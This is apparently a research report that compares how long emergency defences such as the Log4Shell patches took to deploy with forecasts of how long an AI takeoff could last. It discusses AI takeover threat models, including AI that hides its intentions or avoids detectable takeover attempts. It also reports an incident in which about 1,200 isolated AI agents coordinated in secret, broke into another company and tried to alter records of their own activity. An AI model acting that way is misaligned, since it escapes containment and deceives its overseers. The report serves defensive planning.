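# How long emergency defences have taken to deploy, compared with how long an AI takeoff might last

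## What is being compared and how it is measured

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating its own development to far exceeding human ability. Forecasts of its length range from months to years. An emergency defence is a protective measure that a government, company or other body rushes into use after learning of a threat, such as a software patch, a vaccine or a new armoured vehicle. Past emergency defences have taken from days to years to deploy. Comparing the two durations helps show which defences people could still put in place in time if AI systems became dangerous during a takeoff.

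### Why the timing matters

AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes what might follow if the systems took over the rest of the research as well. The worry is that better systems would do more research, faster, and so produce still better systems, in a feedback loop that might fit years of progress into months or less. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they call the evidence for this preliminary.

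If the systems at the end of this process turned against people, a defence would count only if it worked before they acted decisively, meaning in a way that people could no longer reverse. A vaccine plant that was only half built by then would protect nobody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined an AI that can hack into software across the world and manipulate human psychology. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises him as saying that this AI would also avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop.

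Chan and colleagues expect the danger to differ by domain. In computer security, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject each dose of vaccine. Chan and colleagues write that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and would come too late if work began only once the dangerous capabilities existed. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar point about governments, which would have to make decisions far faster than they are designed to. The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a hopeful case in which forecasting is easier to automate than help with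 weapons of mass destruction, so people have better warning tools at any given level of danger.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the problem into a short formula. Let $\tau_{\text{capability}}$ be the typical interval between consequential changes to the AI systems in use, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. A "control lag" exists when

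$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}.$$

The paper measures neither the time available to respond to a change nor the time a response takes. A response that takes longer than the time available does not always leave people unprotected, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a company can hold a system back until the response is ready. Past crash efforts are evidence of how long a response takes, and takeoff forecasts are looser evidence of how much time is available.

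Some writers doubt that it is useful to compare deployment times with the length of a takeoff. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that governments could make laboratories screen DNA orders and could try to improve internet security. But it argues that a superintelligence would find another route, such as a foreign laboratory willing to take its money, a cult it had created, or some channel nobody has thought of. It adds that an AI able to close every hole in the internet would itself be dangerous. On this view, a rogue superintelligence has to be stopped before anyone builds it, so the time needed to roll out defences such as air filters is irrelevant.

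Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that AI would also speed up defence. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline in the present world, but says the scenario gives the attacker enormous powers and leaves everyone else roughly where they are today. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. The historical durations overstate how long defenders would need if Buterin is right, and are irrelevant for most defences if the book's supplement is right. Past cases are not enough to settle which is right, but they show how fast defences were deployed without AI, a baseline that any AI speed-up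 would have to improve on.

### What counts as a defence

Defence here covers four kinds of work. One is finding flaws in software and fixing them before an attacker gets in. Another is protecting people from engineered disease, both with vaccines and with the equipment that Buterin lists, such as air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and tests that show within hours whether someone is infected. He guesses that cleaner air would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3 and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, within his stated range of 10 to 20.

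Hardening power and communications means keeping electricity, telephones and data links running during software or physical attacks. Finally, people need to keep the legal authority, physical access and rehearsed procedure for shutting AI systems down. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers work out with data-centre operators and AI companies how to pause particular AI research workloads, and keep emergency plans for a loss of control.

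The first three match the grouping in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, which covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure. That essay also distinguishes a slow takeover, in which AI infiltrates many systems before a coordinated strike, from a rapid "blitz" on existing weaknesses. A slow takeover gives defenders more time, though they may not know they need it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts measures more broadly into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. Most of the four kinds of work belong under "defend". The comparison excludes rebuilding after a disaster and research on making AI systems trustworthy.

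### Five dates

For each past effort, the comparison needs five dates:

- Threat recognised: the day on which credible evidence of the threat existed.
- Decision: the day on which an authority with the money or power to act ordered the effort.
- First useful deployment: the day on which the defence first protected real users outside a test.
- Half coverage: the day on which half of the intended people, machines or units had it.
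- Near-complete coverage: the day on which only a small remainder still lacked it.

The recognition lag is the time from recognition to decision. The decision-to-deployment time runs from the decision to either first useful deployment or half coverage, and a figure for it means little unless the end point is specified.

Economists have long divided delays in a similar way. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Friedman asked how fast a government can counter a slump, and distinguished three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. The recognition lag in this report covers roughly the first two, because published warnings and signed orders are dated, but there is usually no record of when officials came to believe a warning.

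Two of his observations apply here. He tentatively suggested that the policies a government can start soonest also take longest to work, so anyone who times only one stage would rank them wrongly. He also noted that the lag before recognition could be negative if people could forecast a problem and act before it arrived, though he had a low opinion of the forecasters of his day. People who call for preparing for a takeoff now are relying on that kind of forecast.

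With AI, the recognition date may be unusually hard to determine because the threat, unlike a virus, might deliberately conceal itself. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to be working in isolation on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

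The later dates have a rough parallel in American military procurement. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff, defines "initial operational capability" as the point at which some of the intended units have a system and can use and maintain it. "Full operational capability" means that all of them can. The condition about use and maintenance is worth borrowing because it means that equipment in a warehouse, or with a crew that cannot run it, does not count as deployed.

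### One effort, three months or three years

The measured deployment time of a defence can depend heavily on the choice of dates. In an invented case, a country has 2,000 electricity substations. Researchers show that an intruder could remotely command the circuit breakers to open, and the government eventually pays for a device that blocks such commands.

| Event | Date | Months since threat recognised | Months since decision |
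|---|---|---|---|
| Threat recognised: researchers demonstrate the attack | 1 January, year 1 | 0 | – |
| Decision: the energy minister funds the device | 1 October, year 1 | 9 | 0 |
| First useful deployment: 20 substations have it | 1 January, year 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Half coverage: 1,000 substations have it | 1 October, year 2 | 21 | 12 |
| Near-complete coverage: 1,900 substations have it | 1 January, year 4 | 36 | 27 |

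How long a programme took depends on where the count starts and ends. The same programme can deliver protection in three months and still take three years to get from the researchers' demonstration to near-complete coverage. A table of "fast" and "slow" projects that mixed these two ways of counting would be worthless.

The takeoff also needs a starting point. A one-year takeoff, a length chosen only for illustration, would end with 20 substations protected if it started on the day of the demonstration, and 1,000 if it started on the day of the minister's decision. The engineering is the same in both cases, but only the first year includes the nine months of hesitation before the decision.

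### Head start, tail and harm

A head start is whatever existed before the decision date, such as designs, factories, stocks and trained staff. In the invented case, a manufacturer might already have spent two years developing the device for chemical plants. The three months would then measure how quickly a government can buy the device, and would be weak evidence of how quickly anyone can invent it.

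*Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the United States began mobilising its industry for the First World War only when it declared war in April 1917. Britain and France handed over plans, specifications, working models and complete manufacturing processes. Even so, American industry typically needed 12 to 18 months to go from a first order for artillery to production in quantity. A head start therefore requires factories able to use a design as well as the design itself. For the Second World War the build-up began earlier, with naval expansion in the late 1930s and then French and British orders. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 the country was already mobilising as fast as it could, yet its forces were not fully equipped until late 1943 to early 1944. Measuring from Pearl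 Harbor gives about two years, but leaves out the earlier years of preparation that made that speed possible.

The First World War also shows the difference between completing a defence and completing it before the harm occurs. Output of most American equipment and munitions began to meet wartime needs only a few months before the armistice of November 1918, and output of some items, including tanks, never did. American troops fought largely with British and French weapons. The production effort was on its way to success, but it mostly came too late to protect the soldiers who fought in the spring of 1918.

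The same test applies to the substations. If the attack comes on 1 July of year 2, when 600 of them have the device, the programme still finishes, though only 18 months after the blackout. The 600 protected substations would prevent a good part of the damage from faults that strike at random, but an adversary that chooses its targets would attack the other 1,400. With disease, each protected person also slows the spread to others. Buterin adds that even a partial defence might deter an attack, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has something to lose if the attack half fails.

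The tail is the part that remains unprotected long after half coverage, such as the last 100 substations in the invented case, or old or forgotten equipment in a real one. Median figures can leave it out. Verizon, the American telecoms company, studied more than 13,000 organisations and the software flaws that attackers were known to be using against them. CyberScoop reported that the median time to patch such a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, but that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. Since most of the flaws were not fully fixed, the 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs. The unfinished ones matter more when an attacker needs only one way in.

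### The cases

The historical side of the comparison consists of six cases, each with documented dates: the emergency patching of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, in 2021 and 2022; the mass patching of 2026, in which both defenders and attackers used AI; the factories that switched to making ventilators in 2020; the vaccine campaigns of 1976, 2009 and 2020; three production drives, for armoured vehicles, artillery shells and synthetic rubber; and the Y2K repair of computers that would misread the year 2000. They are varied enough that most kinds of defence against AI at least loosely resemble one of them. They are also efforts that people remember, and lists of remembered efforts tend to favour fast ones.

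The six historical cases match the four kinds of defence unevenly. Patching and vaccination correspond closely to two of them. For power and communications, the nearest comparisons are the production drives, which show how long it takes to make heavy equipment in large quantities, and Y2K, in which engineers had to inspect and correct systems already in service. None of the six cases involved shutting down a system that resisted. With Y2K, everyone also knew years ahead that any harm would begin on 1 January 2000, and defenders against AI can't count on knowing the date in advance.

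## How long forecasters expect a takeoff to last

Published forecasts of how long a takeoff would last range from minutes to decades. Forecasters disagree partly about AI and partly about which events mark a takeoff's start and end. Someone who counts from the day AI can write all of a company's code will report a longer takeoff than someone who counts from the day it can do all of the company's research, even if both expect the same events on the same dates.

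### Early definitions

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides takeoffs into three classes by how long AI takes to go from about as capable as a human to far more capable than any human. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would leave time to set up new institutions and train experts, but in a fast one people could rely only on precautions already in place.

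He also proposed a rough equation for the speed:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next one. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Later models mostly quantify these two variables.

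In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come close to, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, and it could fall into Bostrom's moderate class. Christiano thought the slow version more likely. His definition is of limited use for planning a defence, because businesses can take years to adopt a new technology, so an AI could pass human ability in a laboratory before growth statistics changed.

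### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

A more recent approach is to simulate the research process itself. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this for one leading AI company. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the *AI 2027* scenario.

The takeoff part begins when the company has an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace its entire programming staff. The company can then write and launch experiments much faster, but it has a limited number of computer chips to run them on. Once the chips are busy, extra programming ability adds less and less.

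The next stretch depends on research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. A company with better taste gets more progress out of the same chips. In the simulation, the stretch is short if AI taste is already good when the Automated Coder arrives, if it improves quickly as AI becomes more capable, and if automated coding has sped up research a great deal. The stretch ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary.

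From there the AIs improve themselves without human help. In the simulation, they first become top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They then reach superintelligence, which the project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The simulation tracks skill at AI research and converts it into general ability. The project calls that conversion very rough, which matters for defence because an attacker's skill at hacking or biology is more dangerous than its skill at running machine-learning experiments.

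The last stretch can take months or many years, depending on whether each doubling of AI capability comes sooner than the one before. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last. Better AIs also do more research per month, mainly because their taste improves. A simplified version of the argument shows how much hangs on the balance. Suppose that a doubling multiplies monthly research output by $a$ and multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by $b$. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, the doubling that follows $n$ earlier ones takes

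$$T \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{n} \text{ months.}$$

A modest change in $b$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, can turn an accelerating takeoff into one that slows down. With the invented values $T = 6$ and $a = 2$, if $b$ is 1.5, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.5, then 3.4, and the first five take about 18 months in total. If $b$ is 2.5, they take 6 months, then 7.5, then 9.4, and the first five take about 49 months.

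In some of the project's simulations, the company gets from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls and the company needs more chips to go further. Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the December 2025 version of the model with his own settings. It gave a 26% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under one year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the simulation leaves out AI speeding up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer chips. These adjustments move his median from above three years to between one and three, so much of the forecast depends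 on his judgement rather than the simulation. Lifland thought unknown mistakes in the model would tend to make the real takeoff slower than simulated, but he gave more weight to the reasons to expect a faster one. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on the date when coding becomes fully automated.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its simulated takeoffs somewhat slower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had the simulated company train a new AI before it could benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. According to the project's account of the changes, Brendan Halstead also adjusted his own forecast by hand. In a quarter of his runs he set a minimum of six months from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, to allow for steps in real research that must happen one after another.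 He also capped most runs at two, five or ten years, because he thought AI help with making chips would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals for regulating AI companies, uses a figure of 1.5 years from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Imagined risk assessors settle on this estimate for a takeoff at full speed. The project offers the number "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. The figure is compatible with Lifland's odds, which cover the time to a later milestone.

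### An explosion in software alone

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden asked the narrower question of how far AI could go by improving its own software if the number of chips stayed fixed.

Their central quantity, $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Higher efficiency means getting the same performance from less computing. If better software means proportionally more AI research, progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. In the invented example above, $b = 1.5$ corresponds to an $r$ of about 1.7, and $b = 2.5$ to about 0.76. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2, so their inputs allow both a slowdown and an explosion. They estimated a chance of about 60% that the explosion would compress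 more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

These odds describe how much progress fits into a year, and three years of progress may not be enough to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Davidson and Houlden's method, which relies mainly on past trends in software efficiency. The project thinks research taste would drive an explosion, so it considers its own estimates of taste a better guide. AI has never done all the research, so both groups extend trends from a period when people did most of it.

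### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Outsiders had little evidence on how much AI was speeding up research inside the leading companies until November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of the company's AI.

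The main measurement was METR's comparison of how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. METR included unreleased models and used a single score that Anthropic calculates from many tests, based on its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in his newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump.

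The result also depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would be an error in the baseline.

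Weighing this and other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

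The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with only a doubling in the pace of progress, unless staff overestimate the help they get or lose most of the gain while waiting for chips and results. People still direct the work. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

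Outsiders can check only some of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. The change of slope is therefore the best-documented part of the report, while readers mostly have to trust METR on the 80%.

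METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### The forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They first worked out AI's share of the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on how many chips the company has.

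Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the project's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research its AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending the staff's self-reported speed-up gave mid-2028. None of these three estimates allows for AI speeding up progress further.

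They also kept only the AI Futures Model runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because fewer of the remaining runs had such steep growth.

All the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong. Most of their methods rely on data from Anthropic, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

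The update forecasts dates, so the takeoff's length has to be worked out from them. It came about 14 months before the start of 2028 and gave roughly even odds of top-expert-dominating AI by then. That implies roughly even odds that all the remaining steps to such AI, including the rest of the automation of coding, take no more than 14 months. A takeoff counted from the Automated Coder would be shorter. The update also includes a toy model from Davidson that reaches superintelligence in around a year, provided that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

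Mowshowitz thought that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, posted as thezvi, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. The same post summarises what Christiano said in talks and a podcast that month. Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. This is striking because he had made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. However, a takeover forecast differs from a takeoff forecast because an AI might take control before it is superintelligent. The word "possible" also does not specify a probability.

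### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

A slower takeoff is compatible with METR's measurement. Progress at twice the old speed shows that AI makes research faster, but not that the next doubling of capability will take less time than the last, as an accelerating takeoff requires. In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors argued that the feedback loops in AI research were too weak to sustain themselves. In the notation used earlier, research output grows with each doubling, but $b$ is still larger than $a$. AI could then permanently speed up a company's research without setting off an explosion, and further progress would mostly depend on getting more chips.

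METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress within 12 months, which counts against this view. But METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Twelve months is also a short period for judging a process that might take five years.

The evidence that AI makes individual researchers much faster is also mixed. An earlier METR study, published in February 2026, found that AI made people only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Two months later, an internal Anthropic survey gave an average speedup of 4 times, as Lifland and colleagues noted in August. The two groups used different AI systems, so the results are compatible, but the wide gap is a reason to be careful with estimates based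 on self-reports.

METR had also published a simpler model by its researcher Thomas Kwa early in 2026. He based it on the AI Futures Model but left out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, the two factors that produce fast takeoffs in the original. His median date for AI to do more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions, but in most of his simulations AI software still became at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035. The model predates METR's visit to Anthropic and would presumably give earlier dates now. It shows that a takeoff spread over years can still end with extremely capable AI.

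Physical experiments are another limit. If a fraction $s$ of a project's time goes into steps that nobody can speed up, and AI makes everything else $k$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{k}}.$$

The total speedup never exceeds $1/s$, however large $k$ becomes. A project that spends a fifth of its time waiting for cells to grow can go at most five times as fast, even if the thinking takes no time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years rather than weeks, partly because experiments on cells and animals can only go as fast as the biological processes involved.

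The slow steps in AI research are training runs and large experiments, which is why the project's August change lengthened its simulated takeoffs. But those steps run on computers, and researchers can sometimes replace a large experiment with a smaller one, so physical limits constrain software much less than biology and manufacturing. AI could become superhuman at hacking well before it could build a new weapon or a factory, and a single date for "superintelligence" doesn't show that gap.

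### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | AI about as capable as a human | Superintelligence | None | Slow: decades or centuries; moderate: months or years; fast: minutes to days |
| Christiano, 2018 | No fixed start | First one-year doubling of world output | None | Slow if a complete four-year doubling comes first |
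| AI Futures Project, December 2025, model with Lifland's settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
| Lifland's own judgement, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Between 1 and 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI that does all AI research | No fixed end | None | About 60% for over 3 years of progress in under 1 year; about 20% for over 10 years |
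| Kwa at METR, early 2026 | Early 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research | Late 2032 | Not comparable: no takeoff length |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | 1.5 years, as an example | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Around 14 months | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Davidson's toy model, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Only if software alone can sustain an explosion |
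| Christiano, November 2026 | November 2026 | Possible AI takeover | None | 6 to 12 months |

Only the three rows that start at the Automated Coder give a takeoff length that can be compared with the historical cases, and one of those is an example. The rows that start in November 2026 also include the wait before coding is fully automated. Kwa's row ends roughly where a takeoff would begin.

Three lengths, all counted from the arrival of an Automated Coder, cover most of the plausible range and serve as yardsticks for the historical cases:

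- **3 months** stands for a very fast takeoff. Lifland's 30% covers everything under a year, so three months would have a much smaller chance, and Halstead's six-month minimum would rule it out in a quarter of his runs.
- **18 months** matches the AI Futures Project's example and falls within the range that contains Lifland's median.
- **60 months** stands for a slow takeoff. Lifland left a 40% chance of more than three years, while Halstead thought five years or more quite unlikely once AI helps to make chips. If the feedback loops are as weak as Cunningham and co-authors argue, even 60 months could be too short.

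## An emergency software patch: Log4Shell, 2021 to 2022

A software patch should be among the quickest emergency defences to deploy, because it needs no factory, costs almost nothing to copy and can reach computers around the world within minutes of its release. Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, is a useful test of this because it affected an enormous number of systems and defenders knew immediately that it was urgent.

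### One component in thousands of programs

Most programs keep logs, which are records of what the software and its users have done. Log4j is a free tool that writes logs for programs in Java, a widely used programming language. Volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up data elsewhere while writing a log entry. A flaw in the feature meant that an outsider who got certain text into a log could make the machine run their own code. Analysts at the US government's vulnerability database rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

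Developers had built Log4j into thousands of software packages, which other developers had built into their own products. A hospital might buy a scheduling program whose maker had used a reporting tool that contained Log4j. The hospital would not have chosen Log4j itself, and the program's maker might not have known it was there. Apache had no list of users to warn. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, said in its first report, *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), that lists of the components in each piece of software should in theory have solved this problem. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that kept such lists, and none reported using them to find Log4j.

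### From report to deadline

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Apache thought it would be impractical to keep the flaw secret until everyone was ready, because so many people used Log4j. Software makers had managed something similar in 2008 with a flaw in the internet's address system. Apache's volunteers worked on the fix in public and posted a trial version on 6 December. Three days later a Chinese security firm, BoundaryX, published a warning about the flaw, and Apache then released the fix ahead of schedule. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought BoundaryX might have found the flaw by studying the trial version, but could not confirm this.

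| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | Alibaba's engineer reports the flaw | 0 |
| 5 December | Apache adds a fix to Log4j's source code | 11 |
| 9 December | The flaw becomes public | 15 |
| 10 December | Apache releases the first fix, version 2.15.0 | 16 |
| 14 December | Second flaw, fixed in version 2.16.0 | 20 |
| 17 December | US emergency directive | 23 |
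| 18 December | Third flaw, fixed in version 2.17.0 | 24 |
| 23 December | Deadline for US agencies to act | 29 |
| 28 December | Fourth flaw, fixed in version 2.17.1 | 34 |

Apache intended to write a patch as soon as it learned of the flaw, so the recognition lag was close to zero. Counting from 24 November as the decision date, the first useful deployment took 16 days. Publicity then drew more researchers to Log4j, and they found more flaws, so owners who had updated promptly had to decide up to three more times whether to update.

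The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the security of civilian government networks. Its *Emergency Directive 22-02 Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021) gave civilian agencies six days to check every system that accepted data from the internet. They had to update the affected systems, protect them by other means or take them off the network. CISA closed the directive on 8 April 2022, but a standing rule still required agencies to finish the repairs.

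### Write, find, test, install

To repair a flaw like this one, someone has to write the fix, and then each owner has to find their affected systems, test the new version and install it.

Apache took 11 days to write the first fix and another five to release it. The developers of every product that contained Log4j then had to release a new version. Popular open-source projects did this in about 5.8 days on average, according to *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026), though most were slow to adopt Apache's last fix, which was for a less serious flaw. Qualys (2022), which sells security scanning, found that more than half the installed applications containing Log4j no longer had support from their suppliers. Nobody was likely to write a fix for those applications.

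Tenable, another scanning company, reported in *One in 10 Assets Assessed Are Vulnerable to Log4Shell* that 30% of organisations had not begun to search for the flaw. The disclosure came shortly before the holidays, and Qualys recorded a 20% jump in detections when staff came back after the New Year. Four months after the disclosure, 78% of 200 cloud security managers surveyed still lacked a clear view of what was running in their cloud systems, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Teams Still Struggling to Patch Log4Shell* (2022). One US cabinet department spent 33,000 staff hours on Log4j, or roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person.

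Testing matters because a new version of Log4j can break programs that rely on the old one. *Log4Shell 10 days later* (2021), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz and the accountants EY, estimates that getting access to old machines and testing the patch on them can take weeks. Neither Wiz nor Qualys timed testing separately.

The best estimate of installation time therefore includes testing. Qualys found that its customers took an average of 17 days to fix the flaw after detecting it on a system. Systems reachable from the internet took 12 days, and internal ones took longer. Like Verizon's 43-day median, the 17-day average probably leaves out unfinished repairs, and it excludes the time before detection.

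When an owner knew about a system, writing the fix and applying it each took a little over two weeks. Finding the systems took longest. None of these companies measured the search time directly, but many organisations were still searching months after the other steps had become routine. The Cyber Safety Review Board likewise found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, but most organisations lacked an accurate inventory.

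Attackers needed far less time. One company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines within two hours of the disclosure, and Qualys counted nearly a million attempted attacks in the first 72 hours. Before patching, owners could partly protect their systems by blocking suspicious traffic, deleting the faulty part of Log4j or disconnecting machines, so counts of unpatched systems overstate how many were open to attack. By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and it judged that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It also warned that many organisations did not record such attacks and that nobody had a reliable overall count, so the mild outcome is weak evidence that patching was fast enough.

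### Half coverage and the tail

The share of systems fixed depends on what the researchers counted. Wiz and EY looked at cloud systems in more than 200 large organisations. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) covers Java libraries, which are reusable components for building programs, and treats a library as fixed once its latest version no longer brings in a vulnerable version of Log4j. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2022) counts an organisation as fixed only if it has no vulnerable systems left.

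| Time since disclosure | What was counted | Share fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | Affected cloud systems, average per organisation | 30% | Wiz |
| 10 days | The same | 45% | Wiz |
| Over 2 months | Log4j installations | 70% | Qualys |
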